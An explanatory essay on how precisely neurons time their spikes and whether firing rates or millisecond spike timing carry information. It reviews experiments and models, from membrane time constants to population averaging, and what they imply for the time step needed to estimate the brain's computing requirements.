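# The temporal precision of neurons and the time resolution needed to model them

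## How neurons signal in time, and four meanings of time resolution

The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Most signal to one another with spikes, or action potentials, which are voltage pulses lasting about a millisecond. All the spikes of a given neuron have roughly the same shape. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, concludes that the shape cannot carry information, so a neuron must transmit information through whether and when it spikes. Neuroscientists still disagree about how small a difference in spike timing can matter.

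Some researchers hold that firing rates are enough to describe how neurons signal. A firing rate is the number of spikes per second, averaged over a stated time window (tens of milliseconds, say), over repeated trials or over a group of neurons. Others hold that individual spike times carry information, and that some of it is lost if those times are rounded to anything much coarser than a few milliseconds. A narrower claim is that differences well below a millisecond matter in particular circuits, such as those barn owls use to locate sounds. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and guessed that rates suffice in many contexts but not all. Panzeri, Engel and Celotto (2026), in *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code*, reviewed three decades of experiments and concluded more firmly that timing matters.

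The answer also affects estimates of how much computing it would take to do what the brain does. Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s means operations per second. Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted brain estimates as one input to its forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive. Such estimates can depend heavily on the time step, which is the amount of simulated time a program advances in one update. With a step of 1 ms, a program that updates every synapse (a junction between neurons) at every step performs 1,000 updates per synapse per second. Carlsmith estimates that a spike reaches an average synapse only 0.1 to 1 times a second, so a program that updated synapses only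 when spikes arrived would perform between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth as many updates.

### From one spike to the next

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, and this difference produces a voltage across the membrane. *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites* (Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues, 2025) reports an average voltage of about −64 mV in human cortical cells at rest. If the voltage rises to a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back within about a millisecond, which is called a spike. The spike then travels down the axon, and the trip took about 0.33 ms over a stretch of a little under 0.3 mm.

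The axon ends at a synapse, where a thin gap separates it from the next neuron, usually from a dendrite. The spike lets calcium into the axon terminal, which can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the other side. The receptors then open channels that let current flow. Oláh and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected cells and found that, in both rats and humans, the voltage in the second cell began to change an average of 1.1 ms after the spike peaked in the first.

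How long a synaptic current lasts depends on the receptor. *Modeling Synapses* (Roth and van Rossum, 2009) collects measurements made near body temperature. AMPA receptors are the fast receptors for the transmitter glutamate. In large pyramidal cells, a major type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, AMPA current rises with a time constant of 0.2 ms and decays with one of 1.7 ms. NMDA receptors also respond to glutamate, but their current takes about 2 ms to rise and decays with time constants of 19 to 89 ms, depending on the cell. Inhibitory current through GABA-A receptors decays with time constants of 2.5 to 6.5 ms in the hippocampal cells listed, slower than the AMPA current but faster than the NMDA current.

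The voltage change outlasts a fast current. Its rise follows the current, but its fall depends mainly on how quickly charge leaks out of the membrane, so an AMPA current that is over in a few milliseconds leaves a voltage change that lasts for tens. The change also has to spread from the dendrite to the cell body. In computer models that Oláh and colleagues fitted to real cells, the peak of the response took 2.3 ms on average to get there in human neurons and 3.2 ms in rat neurons. (These delays exceed the 1.1 ms above because they time the peak of the response, and the 1.1 ms runs only to its first sign.)

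A single input is usually too small to make a cortical neuron fire. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) examined the injected current that tended to precede spikes in rat cortex and calculated that it matched about ten excitatory synaptic currents arriving within 10 ms. How long the membrane holds its charge determines whether ten inputs combine or fade separately.

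### The leaky membrane and its time constant

The membrane is a good insulator but an imperfect one. It stores charge, like a capacitor, and lets some of it leak out, like a resistor. Let v be the voltage measured from its resting value, C the capacitance, R the leak resistance and I the incoming current. Part of the current leaks away and the rest charges the membrane:

I(t) = v/R + C dv/dt

Multiplying by R and rearranging gives the leaky-membrane equation:

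τ dv/dt = −v + R I(t), with τ = RC

When the input stops, the voltage decays exponentially, v(t) = v(0) exp(−t/τ). The time constant τ is the time the voltage takes to fall to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value.

Oláh and colleagues fitted these quantities to five human cells. On average, a square centimetre of membrane had a resistance of 17,120 Ω and a capacitance of 0.70 µF. Multiplying the two gives a τ of about 12 ms. The size of the cell doesn't affect τ, because more membrane means more capacitance and proportionally less resistance.

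Suppose a volley of inputs lifts such a cell 6 mV above rest and then stops. After 1 ms, 5.5 mV remains; after 12 ms, 2.2 mV; after 24 ms, 0.8 mV; and after 36 ms, 0.3 mV. If the threshold is 9 mV above rest, a second 6 mV volley can fire the cell only if at least 3 mV remains from the first, so it must arrive within 12 × ln 2, or 8.3 ms. This is an integration window, the time within which separate inputs can combine to affect a neuron's response. The voltages are invented, and a different threshold would give a different window, but for given voltages the window is proportional to τ.

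The equation so far does not produce spikes, so modellers add a rule. When v reaches the threshold, they record a spike at that moment and reset the voltage to a lower value. The result is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron.

*Neuronal Dynamics* gives 10 ms as a typical time constant, but the value varies considerably between cells. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* reports a range of 12 to 22 ms for cells in the upper layers of human cortex. *In vitro characterization of intrinsic properties and local synaptic inputs* reports an average of 15 ms in macaque motor cortex. *Two contrasting mediodorsal thalamic circuits target the mouse medial prefrontal cortex* reports medians of 57 and 74 ms for two groups of neurons in the mouse thalamus, a relay structure beneath the cortex. τ can also change within a single cell. Inhibitory synapses open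 channels, which lowers R and shortens τ for as long as the channels stay open.

### Four quantities that share a name

A time constant of 12 ms invites the thought that a neuron cannot time anything much more finely than 12 ms. The thought is wrong, and it comes from running together quantities that all go by the name of time resolution:

- the jitter of spikes, which is the spread in the time of a given spike when the same input repeats
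- the timescale on which spikes carry information that later neurons, and finally behaviour, make use of
- the time constants of biological processes, such as the decay of a synaptic current or of the membrane voltage
- the time step that a numerical method needs to solve a model's equations accurately enough.

The experiment by Mainen and Sejnowski shows that a neuron's jitter can be much smaller than its membrane time constant. They took slices of rat cortex, blocked the synapses with drugs, and injected the same current into a cell 20 to 25 times. When the current fluctuated rapidly, somewhat as real synaptic input does, most responses had a jitter of 1 to 2 ms, and the most precise had less than 1 ms. The membrane time constant, which they reported for seven of the cells, averaged 29.7 ms.

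The two numbers can differ more than tenfold because the time constant describes how slowly a voltage decays, while jitter depends on how steeply the voltage is rising when it reaches the threshold. If noise shifts the voltage by 0.5 mV while it is rising at 1 mV per millisecond, the crossing moves by about 0.5 ms. If the voltage is rising at only 0.05 mV per millisecond, the same noise moves the crossing by 10 ms. Constant current produced both small and large jitter in the slices. The first spike, which followed the abrupt onset of the current, had a jitter of about 0.6 ms. After that, no sharp change in the current set the timing of the spikes, so small errors in successive intervals added up, and the jitter reached 31 ms by the end of a 0.9-second train.

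The time step is a property of the simulation rather than of the cell. A programmer might model such a cell with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of the ion currents behind the spike. Carlsmith cites a figure of about 120 FLOPs per 0.1 ms of simulated time for that model. A step of 0.1 ms doesn't show that the brain uses differences of 0.1 ms, because the step has to follow fast-moving variables during a spike whether or not anything downstream depends on them. Likewise, a step of 20 ms doesn't show that 20 ms is fine enough for the brain. The leaky-membrane equation has an exact solution between inputs, so a program can advance 20 ms in one multiplication without any error.

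The slice experiment does not establish the timescale of information in use, because a slice receives no sights or sounds and guides no behaviour. Mainen and Sejnowski wrote that their result did not prove that precise timing has any physiological significance. If an animal with such neurons relied only on spike counts over 100 ms, a single cell would have a simulation step of 0.1 ms, a jitter of 1 ms, a membrane time constant of 30 ms and a timescale of use of 100 ms. The largest is a thousand times the smallest, and any of the four could be called the neuron's time resolution.

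### Six timescales of the neural code

Experiments on the neural code try to measure jitter and use, but both need to be divided more finely. Panzeri and colleagues sort the timescales in this literature into six kinds, each measured by its own procedure. Most of these procedures require a measure of how much information spikes carry about a stimulus. One such measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing the spikes reduces uncertainty about the stimulus. A simpler one is the share of trials on which a decoding program correctly identifies the stimulus from the spikes alone.

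- The maximal temporal precision of spiking is the smallest jitter a neuron can achieve. Experimenters repeat an identical input, measure the jitter, try other kinds of input and keep the best result. What the spikes might mean plays no part in it.
- The encoding time window is the shortest stretch of the response that contains all the information the neuron provides about the stimulus. To find it, experimenters accumulate information from the onset of the stimulus and note when the total stops growing. It takes 30 to 40 ms in the part of rat cortex that responds to whiskers, when the question is which whisker moved, and several hundred milliseconds for some responses to taste.
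- The encoding timescale is the coarsest resolution at which experimenters can measure spike times without losing information about the stimulus. They sort the spikes into time bins of various widths, compute the information at each width, and look for the widest bin that still gives the maximum. Results range from under 1 ms in some neurons near the sense organs to more than 100 ms for taste in the cortex.
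- The maximal temporal discrimination precision is the smallest difference in spike timing that an animal can tell apart. Here the experimenters create the spikes themselves, with electrodes or with light, in two groups of neurons. They train the animal to distinguish simultaneous from staggered stimulation and find the shortest stagger at which it still beats chance.
- The encoding-readout intersection timescale concerns information that is both present in the spikes and reflected in what the animal does. On each trial, experimenters decode the stimulus from the spikes and check whether a correct decoding goes with a correct choice by the animal. They repeat the analysis at different bin widths and take the coarsest one at which the link is as strong as it gets.
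- The information consistency timescale is the time over which neurons go on carrying the same information in the same form. Experimenters decode the stimulus moment by moment and measure how quickly the correlation between the results at two moments falls as the gap between them grows. It can run to seconds, even where the encoding timescale is a few milliseconds.

The encoding timescale can be coarser than the maximal precision of spiking but never finer, since nothing can depend reliably on timing differences smaller than the jitter. Likewise, the intersection timescale can be coarser than the encoding timescale but never finer. The encoding window matters because comparing it with the encoding timescale shows whether spike times carry information beyond tracking changes in the stimulus. In the whisker experiments, the encoding timescale was 5 ms, well inside the window of 30 to 40 ms,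 and the identity of the whisker did not change during that window. The spike times therefore carried information about something static and could not have been merely tracking changes in the stimulus.

Much of the dispute over rates and timing concerns the gap between what spikes encode and what the brain uses. *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (Panzeri, Janotte and colleagues, 2022), an earlier review, pointed out that studies of encoding alone tacitly assume an ideal decoder. Such a decoder extracts all the information in the spikes and passes it on to behaviour; real neurons may not.

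The 2026 review illustrates the distinctions with an imaginary neuron that responds to two pictures, a chameleon and a lion. The chameleon usually evokes two spikes, about 10 ms after the picture appears, and the lion usually evokes three, at about 90 ms. Each spike shifts by only a few milliseconds from trial to trial, so the precision of spiking is high. But 50 ms bins are enough to tell which picture appeared, because the chameleon's spikes fall in the first bin and the lion's in the second. If the jitter has a standard deviation of 5 ms, an early spike would have to arrive eight standard deviations late to land in the wrong bin. Measuring the spikes to the nearest millisecond adds no information about which picture appeared, so the encoding timescale is about 50 ms.

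The coarse figure depends on the pair of pictures as much as on the neuron. Suppose two other pictures evoke spikes only 10 ms apart, so that the two spreads overlap. Telling these pictures apart requires a resolution of about 10 ms, even though the neuron and its jitter are the same.

In the lion and chameleon example, suppose that later neurons ignore timing and only count spikes over the full 100 ms, so that the animal takes two or fewer spikes to mean a chameleon and three or more to mean a lion. Because the counts vary a little, the animal will choose wrongly on some trials where the spike times would have given the right answer. The intersection timescale here is 100 ms. An experimenter who measured only this neuron's jitter would report a precision of a few milliseconds, but a spike count would still be the right description for explaining the animal's choices.

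## The case that firing rates are enough

Defenders of firing rates usually start from the cortex, where spike trains look disorderly. Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization*, argued that the timing of individual cortical spikes conveys little or no information. On their account, neurons with similar responses work in groups. Each neuron fires irregularly, and the group conveys information through its average rate.

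The irregularity appears when experimenters repeat a stimulus. *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons* (Shadlen and Newsome, 1998) describes a neuron in a monkey's area MT, a part of the visual cortex that specialises in motion. The monkey saw the same two-second pattern of moving dots 210 times. The neuron's firing rate rose and fell at about the same moments on every trial, between roughly 15 and 220 spikes per second, but the individual spikes came at different times. In one 100 ms stretch when the rate was fairly steady, the intervals between spikes averaged 7.35 ms, with a standard deviation of 5.28 ms. The neuron fired an average of 12.8 spikes in that stretch, and counts of 10 or 15 were not unusual.

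If a neuron fired as a Poisson process, the chance of a spike at any moment would depend only on the current rate, not on when the last spike came, and the variance of its spike count would equal the mean. Over 500 randomly chosen stretches of the recording, the variance of the MT neuron's spike count was about 1.3 times the mean, which is typical of the visual cortex. Shadlen and Newsome concluded that the stimulus sets the rate from moment to moment and that the timing of individual spikes is effectively random.

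### Averaging over many neurons

A neuron this erratic is a poor signal by itself, but a later neuron can listen to many of them. Suppose it receives spikes from N independent Poisson neurons, each firing at rate r, and counts them all over a window T. It expects NrT spikes. The variance is also NrT, so the standard deviation is √(NrT), and dividing by the mean gives

relative error = 1/√(NrT)

At 40 spikes per second, one neuron fires four spikes in 100 ms, give or take two, which is an error of 50%. A hundred such neurons together fire 400 spikes, give or take 20, and the error falls to 5%.

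Because N and T enter only as a product, more neurons can make up for less time. Estimating a rate of 40 spikes per second to within 10% takes 2.5 seconds with one neuron, 25 ms with a hundred and 2.5 ms with a thousand. It therefore matters whether "rate" means an average over time or over neurons, and *Philosophy of the Spike* (Brette, 2015) distinguishes the two. A single neuron's rate over time can only follow slow changes, but a population rate can change within milliseconds, even if no neuron in it fires often enough to show the change. A third average, over trials, is mainly a tool for experimenters, since an animal usually has to act on a single presentation. Shadlen and Newsome defend a population rate, so someone who agrees with them need not think that the brain ignores everything faster than tens of milliseconds.

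The anatomy seems to suit this scheme. A cortical neuron receives 3,000 to 10,000 synapses, and more than half are thought to come from cells within 0.1 to 0.2 mm, which tend to have similar preferences. But the same anatomy undermines the assumption of independence. Neighbouring cells share some of their inputs, so they also share some of their noise, and averaging cannot remove noise that every cell has in common. In the visual cortex, the spike counts of neighbouring neurons typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 across trials. If every pair has correlation ρ, the formula becomes

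relative error = √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / (NrT)]

With ρ = 0.2, a hundred neurons firing at 40 spikes per second for 100 ms give an error of 22.8%, compared with 5% if they were independent. A thousand neurons give 22.4%. A hundred weakly correlated neurons are thus about as accurate as five independent ones, and Shadlen and Newsome infer that adding neurons beyond 50 to 100 improves the estimate little. They describe a group of that size as giving a reliable estimate within a single interval between one neuron's spikes, or 10 to 50 ms. "Reliable" seems generous, since by their own formula the error over one such interval is about 45% when ρ is 0.2.

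In *Limits to the temporal fidelity of cortical spike rate signals*, Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) studied how shared noise affects a changing firing rate signal. They simulated groups of neurons whose average rate made one brief oscillation between 0 and 100 spikes per second, and measured the fastest oscillation that a detector could distinguish from steady firing 76% of the time. The limit was 576 Hz for a hundred independent neurons, but about 50 Hz for a hundred neurons correlated at 0.2. Adding more neurons did not raise the limit for the correlated neurons.

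The second figure depends on how tightly the correlated spikes cluster. Mazurek and Shadlen first assumed clusters about 2 ms wide. When they used a width of 9 ms and a correlation of 0.21, the averages for pairs of neurons in MT, the limit rose to 115 Hz, or one cycle in about 9 ms. They gave their detector the timing and frequency of the oscillation in advance, so real neurons may do worse. If MT is representative, a population rate in the cortex can follow changes over about 10 ms but not over 1 ms. The limit applies only to averaging, and Mazurek and Shadlen accept that neurons can represent faster signals by other means, as neurons in the auditory brainstem do.

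### Why cortical neurons fire irregularly

Softky and Koch pointed out in 1993 that a neuron adding up hundreds of irregular inputs should fire at regular intervals, because the irregularities should largely cancel. Cortical neurons fire irregularly, which is a puzzle for the rate view. One possible explanation is that they don't average their inputs, and fire only when several arrive almost together. Their irregular spikes would then mark irregular but meaningful events.

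Shadlen and Newsome compared this idea with two others in a leaky integrate-and-fire model that replaces the voltage with a running count. Each excitatory input spike raises the count by one step. The model receives 300 inputs, each firing at 50 spikes per second, which makes about 1,500 input spikes in 100 ms. To fire no faster than its inputs, it must produce only about five spikes in that time.

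A high threshold of 150 steps works with a time constant of 20 ms, but the neuron then fires almost as regularly as a clock. Each input is also too weak. It moves the model neuron less than 1% of the way to threshold, while recordings suggest that one input moves a cortical neuron 3 to 10% of the way.

A threshold of 16 steps and a time constant of 1 ms make the neuron a coincidence detector, and its output is irregular enough. But measured membrane time constants in the cortex are typically at least ten times longer, and Shadlen and Newsome found that even 3 ms was too long to keep the output irregular.

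Their preferred solution keeps the 20 ms time constant, sets the threshold at 15 steps and adds as much inhibition as excitation, with each inhibitory input lowering the count by one. The count rises and falls at random, and the neuron fires whenever it reaches the threshold. In these simulations, the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes averaged 0.87 of their mean, close to the value of 1 for a Poisson process. Making the inputs more regular had little effect on the output, so the irregularity came from the balance between excitation and inhibition.

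Softky objected that even a balanced neuron is sensitive to coincidences, because excitatory inputs tend to bunch just before its spikes. In *Is there a signal in the noise?*, Shadlen and Newsome (1995) tested this objection by taking all the input that had reached a model neuron in the 2 ms before one of its spikes and inserting the same pattern into a fresh stream of input. The neuron failed to fire 70 to 80% of the time. Whether it fired depended heavily on its voltage when the pattern arrived, so a spike could not signal to a later neuron that a particular pattern had just occurred.

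The replay shows how a balanced neuron behaves, but not whether cortical neurons are balanced in this way. Softky had also built a model in which active channels in the dendrites, together with strong inhibition, let only near-simultaneous inputs through to the cell body. Shadlen and Newsome thought this fanciful because it went so far beyond the data, but they granted that it was logically possible and that such a neuron could pass on precise timing. They also agreed that an overwhelming barrage of excitation would produce a precisely timed spike in any neuron. Whether firing rates are enough therefore depends largely on what real dendrites do and how often strong barrages arrive, and a simple counting model cannot determine either.

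### One extra spike in rat cortex

Variation between trials could also come from activity elsewhere in the brain that carries information about, say, how alert the animal is. To get around this, London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, asked how far two trials would diverge if the only difference between them were one added spike.

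They first estimated how many further spikes one spike causes. In the barrel cortex of anaesthetised rats, a region that processes touch from the whiskers, they injected 40 cells with small currents shaped like synaptic ones. The chance of a spike in the next 5 ms rose by 0.061 for each picocoulomb of charge. From published recordings, they estimated that an average excitatory connection delivers 0.31 picocoulombs per spike, which raises the chance by about 0.019. A neuron connects to some 1,500 others, so one extra spike causes about 1,500 × 0.019, or 28 ± 13, more spikes in the neurons it reaches.

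London and colleagues checked the estimate in a second experiment. They forced single spikes in ten neurons, about 13,000 times in all, and recorded from the surrounding cells with a 16-site probe. From the first experiment, they had predicted that the average neighbour's rate would rise by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second for 10 to 20 ms. They observed a rise of 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second.

Inhibition limits how far the extra spikes multiply. If each one went on causing 28 others, there would be 17 million after five rounds. But extra spikes in inhibitory cells prevent spikes in other cells, and extra and missing spikes increasingly cancel, until new differences between the two trials appear only as fast as old ones vanish. London and colleagues calculated that a neuron's voltage would by then vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 2.2 to 4.5 mV, for reasons unrelated to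 the stimulus.

Noise of that size blurs spike times unless the voltage is rising quickly. By London and colleagues' criterion, a spike is precise to 1 ms only if the voltage moves by two standard deviations, or 4.4 to 9 mV, within that millisecond. In recordings from nine cells, such jumps occurred about once every 10,000 seconds (roughly three hours) per neuron. Jumps fast enough for 5 ms precision occurred less than once every 100 seconds, and jumps fast enough for 10 to 20 ms precision occurred less than once every 40 seconds. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on average firing rates across large populations of neurons.

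London and colleagues apply their conclusion to slowly varying stimuli and higher-order computation, and do not claim that the cortex ignores spike timing altogether. They note that the rats were anaesthetised and that large, fast jumps may be more common in waking animals. Their analysis also assumed that inputs simply add up, but experiments in brain slices have shown that well-timed inputs to one dendritic branch can trigger a precise spike without a large voltage swing at the cell body beforehand. Theories such as synfire chains, in which one group of neurons sets off the next with a synchronous volley, rely on the kind of strong, sudden input that would overcome the noise. London and colleagues also accept that other experimenters have found millisecond timing in the same region when the stimulus changes rapidly.

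More recently, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to add a few spikes over 100 ms to one neuron at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice, while imaging 100 to 300 of its neighbours. About 15% of the neighbours fired more and fewer than 1% fired less. By chance alone, their test would count about 2.5% of neighbours as firing more and 2.5% as firing less, and decreases are hard to detect in cells that seldom fire. Only 5 to 8% of pairs of nearby pyramidal cells in these layers have a direct connection, so much of the effect probably travelled through intermediate cells.

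Ribeiro and colleagues also stimulated single cells in a simulated network of 90,000 excitatory units. The network best reproduced their recordings when each spike set off about one more on average, far fewer than the 28 estimated for rats. The difference comes from the number of connections, which was about 43 per unit in the simulation and an estimated 1,500 in rats. The chance of transmission at each connection was nearly the same, at 2.3% in the simulation and 1.9% in rats. Because the simulation has no inhibitory cells, its activity would grow out of control with 1,500 connections of that strength. In a real cortex, inhibition can hold overall activity steady while the pattern of spikes still changes a great deal.

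### Decoding from spike counts

If rates are enough, a program given only spike counts in fairly wide windows should be able to recover a good deal of information. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in their mice by stimulating up to ten cells in shuffled order, then giving two machine-learning programs the spike counts of the other neurons over 132 ms. The counts did not include the order of spikes within that window. The programs identified the stimulated cell correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 10 to 25% for guessing.

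The result seems to conflict with part of London and colleagues' argument. They reasoned that an extra spike changes the network's activity, but that the activity cannot encode which extra spike caused the change because the network quickly loses information about its past. In the mice, the activity did identify the source, at least when the source fired several spikes and the programs used the network's immediate response. Accuracy fell rapidly once the stimulation ended, so the information was lost, but it lasted long enough for coarse spike counts to identify the source.

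The decoding only partly supports the case for rates. It shows that spike counts over 132 ms can carry quite specific information, which in this experiment lay largely in which neurons became more active. It doesn't rule out that finer timing would have added information, because the microscope took one frame every 22 ms and Ribeiro and colleagues had to infer spikes from slower changes in fluorescence.

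Other experiments raise doubt about the need for large populations. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* reviews experiments showing that stimulating a single neuron in the motor cortex can move a whisker, and that stimulating one in the barrel cortex produces a weak but statistically significant behavioural response. If the brain used only the averages of large groups, stimulating one cell should have almost no effect on behaviour. These results are evidence against a strict version of population averaging, but they don't show whether the animal responds to the number of added spikes or to their timing.

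### Whether variability is noise

Brette thinks the argument from variability fails at the first step, because a neuron's different responses to the same stimulus show only that the stimulus alone does not determine the response. The near-random intervals between spikes are also weak evidence, because one would expect the same intervals, for a given average rate, if the neuron carried as much information as possible in its spike times.

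A neuron's response to the same stimulus may vary because the brain is never in the same state twice, rather than because of noise. The animal's attention shifts, its expectations change, and spontaneous activity continues between stimuli. Brette cites recordings from the visual cortex in which the activity of other neurons on the same trial predicted much of how far a neuron's response departed from its average. The low jitter that Mainen and Sejnowski found in isolated cells also supports this explanation.

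Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found something similar in behaving mice. They recorded from the barrel cortex while the mice felt for objects with their whiskers, and related the spikes to the moment of each touch. The variance of the responses was below the Poisson value and often as low as possible. The minimum is not always zero, because a neuron that averages 1.5 spikes per touch must fire one spike on some touches and two on others. In these cells at least, much of what could have been mistaken for noise was variation in what the whiskers were doing. The shared fluctuations that limit averaging in Mazurek and Shadlen's simulations could likewise be partly signal, if later neurons have some independent information about their causes.

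This objection does not defeat London and colleagues' argument, because the argument concerns trials that start out identical. Brette argues instead that sensitivity to a single spike is a sign of chaos, and that chaotic systems are not random. Forecasters can't predict the weather a month ahead, yet a sharp fall in pressure still tends to bring rain within hours. Similarly, a network might never repeat a long sequence of spikes at the same times after a stimulus, but still produce short patterns that recur and have consistent effects. Most timing theories depend only on when neurons fire relative to one another, over a few tens of milliseconds at most, and comparing one neuron's voltage across trials does not directly measure this.

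Brette adds that precise coordination can make single neurons look unreliable. Suppose two neurons have the same effect on the cells they drive, and the network needs exactly one spike from the pair at a particular moment. A trivial difference in their states may determine which one fires. An experimenter who recorded either neuron alone would see it fire on about half the trials and call it noisy, although the pair produced the right spike at the right time on every trial.

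None of this shows that the cortex does use precise timing, but it changes the test to whether a neuron's firing rate can be worked out from the rates of its inputs alone. Brette imagines recording a neuron's inputs over many trials and then shuffling them, so that one input's spikes might come from the first trial and another's from the seventh. Every input keeps its trial-averaged rate at each moment, but any synchrony particular to a single trial disappears. If the neuron responds much as before, its input rates were enough to predict its response. If it had been firing because its inputs were synchronous, it will now fall quiet, and those rates could not have predicted the difference, however finely they follow time.

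## The case for millisecond spike timing

Cortical neurons fire so irregularly in the living brain that many researchers doubted they could fire precisely enough to carry information in spike times. But the irregularity might come from a neuron's input rather than from the neuron itself. Mainen and Sejnowski designed their 1995 slice experiment to separate these two sources. They blocked the synapses and supplied the current themselves, so almost all the variation between trials had to come from the cell's own spike-generating machinery.

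An extra spike occasionally appears or one goes missing, so the seventh spike on one trial may not correspond to the seventh on the next. Mainen and Sejnowski therefore pooled the spikes from all the trials and plotted the firing rate against time. They counted an event wherever the rate rose above three times the cell's average. They defined reliability as the share of all spikes that fell within events, and precision as the jitter, meaning the standard deviation of spike times within an event, averaged over events. A neuron could be reliable without being precise if all its spikes fell within broad events, or the reverse if many stray spikes fell between sharp ones.

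With fluctuating current, nearly all the spikes in each of the ten cells' best set of trials fell within events, and the jitter was below 1 ms. Larger fluctuations made the cells more reliable, and faster ones made them more precise. With constant current, the jitter grew to tens of milliseconds, but the standard deviation of the spike count was still only about 10% of the mean, compared with 5% for fluctuating current. A cell therefore needed quickly changing input to produce dependable spike times, but not to produce a dependable firing rate.

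### Noise divided by slope

The difference comes from how steeply the voltage is rising when it reaches the threshold. As a formula, the jitter is roughly

σ_t ≈ σ_V / (dV/dt at threshold)

where σ_V is the standard deviation of the voltage noise. Amil, Albesa-González and Verschure (2024), in *Theta oscillations optimize a speed-precision trade-off in phase coding neurons*, derived the same relation for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and found that it agreed well with simulations at realistic noise levels. It holds when the noise is small and the voltage rises in a nearly straight line near the threshold.

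Suppose a membrane has a time constant of 30 ms, close to the average in the slices, and a threshold 15 mV above rest. Its noise is 0.3 mV, within the range of 0.05 to 0.5 mV that Mainen and Sejnowski measured in resting cells. If a steady current would eventually raise the voltage to V∞ mV above rest, the leaky-membrane equation gives a slope at threshold of (V∞ − 15)/30 mV per ms.

Suppose the current is weak and V∞ is 16.5 mV. The voltage takes 72 ms to climb from rest to threshold and crosses it at 0.05 mV per millisecond, so the jitter is 0.3/0.05, or 6 ms. Now suppose a surge of current would take the voltage to 45 mV if it lasted. With the same membrane and noise, the voltage reaches threshold in 12 ms and crosses it at 1 mV per millisecond, so the jitter is 0.3 ms, a twentieth of what it was with the weak current.

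Under constant current the errors also add up. *Spike Generating Dynamics and the Conditions for Spike-Time Precision in Cortical Neurons* (Gutkin, Ermentrout and Rudolph, 2003) points out that each interval starts from the last spike. If the intervals are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the Nth spike time is Nσ² and its jitter is σ√N. The slowly driven cell above fires about 14 times a second, so its twelfth spike comes after nearly 0.9 seconds. The calculated jitter for that spike is 6 × √12, or 21 ms, compared with the 31 ms measured in the slices. With fluctuating current, the latest upswing sets the time of the next spike and largely erases earlier errors. In Gutkin and colleagues' simulations with such current, the jitter stayed about the same from the first event to the last.

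Faster input makes spikes more precise only up to a point, because the membrane smooths out very rapid changes. When Gutkin and colleagues drove their model neuron with an oscillating current, slow oscillations acted much like a constant current and gave imprecise spikes. The neuron fired once per cycle with low jitter over a wide middle range of frequencies, but above roughly 70 Hz it could no longer fire on every cycle.

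The formula also treats the threshold as fixed, but in real cells it varies. *Impact of Fast Sodium Channel Inactivation on Spike Threshold Dynamics* considers a threshold that fluctuates because individual sodium channels open and close at random. If the voltage rises slowly, the threshold has time to fluctuate many times and may drop to meet the voltage early, whereas a fast rise leaves it little time to change. A fluctuating threshold is therefore another source of jitter, and it too causes the most jitter when the voltage rises slowly.

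### Measuring information in wide and narrow bins

To show that spike times carry information about the world, researchers have to measure the encoding timescale, which is the coarsest time resolution at which no information about the stimulus is lost. Precise firing in a slice is not enough to show this.

Suppose a neuron fires one spike after either of two equally common stimuli. After stimulus A, the spike comes at 10 to 15 ms on 90% of trials and at 15 to 20 ms on the rest. After stimulus B, the proportions are reversed. Within each 5 ms stretch, the spike is equally likely to come at any moment. With 5 ms bins, the spike provides 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify the stimulus with certainty. With 1 ms bins, it still provides 0.53 bits, because its position within a stretch adds no information about the stimulus. With a single bin from 10 to 20 ms, every trial gives a count of one,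 so the count provides no information. The encoding timescale is therefore 5 ms.

Narrow bins make it harder to estimate information from limited data. A 40 ms response divided into 1 ms bins can take about a trillion forms, even if no bin holds more than one spike. An experimenter with a few hundred trials will never see most of them, so chance differences between the responses to two stimuli can be mistaken for information about the stimulus. Results at this resolution therefore depend on methods that correct for small samples.

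For the primary sensory areas of the cortex, Panzeri and colleagues give encoding timescales of 2 to 5 ms for touch, 5 to 10 ms for hearing, 10 to 100 ms for vision and smell, and more than 100 ms for taste. Neurons in the thalamus and closer to the sense organs tend to be more precise, with timescales from under 1 ms to a few milliseconds. Many of the studies used natural sounds or films, so the short timescales are not just a product of artificial stimuli. A single neuron can also use several timescales at once, encoding some features of a stimulus in the fine timing of its spikes and others in slower changes in its firing rate.

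"Millisecond timing" thus describes touch and hearing fairly well, but it doesn't describe taste. In vision, the spike-timing and rate-coding views may nearly agree, because the population rate in Mazurek and Shadlen's simulations could follow changes over about 10 ms, which appears to be precise enough for the visual cortex.

### Fast stimuli and truly temporal codes

The encoding timescale depends on the stimulus as well as on the sense. Panzeri and colleagues report that it is usually a few times finer than the fastest changes in the stimulus, and they compare this to digital recording, which needs several samples per cycle to capture a wave. A light that brightens and dims every 40 ms might call for spike times accurate to about 10 ms. Under the slope account, neurons can spike more precisely when the stimulus changes quickly because such a stimulus can also push the voltage quickly through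 the threshold.

In the whisker experiments, neurons used a timescale of 5 ms within a window of 30 to 40 ms to signal which whisker had moved. Panzeri and colleagues call such a code truly temporal. Defenders of firing rates can argue that if precise spikes occur only when the stimulus changes quickly, they may just reflect a rate that rises and falls with the stimulus. The whisker experiments are a counterexample because the information the neurons signalled did not change.

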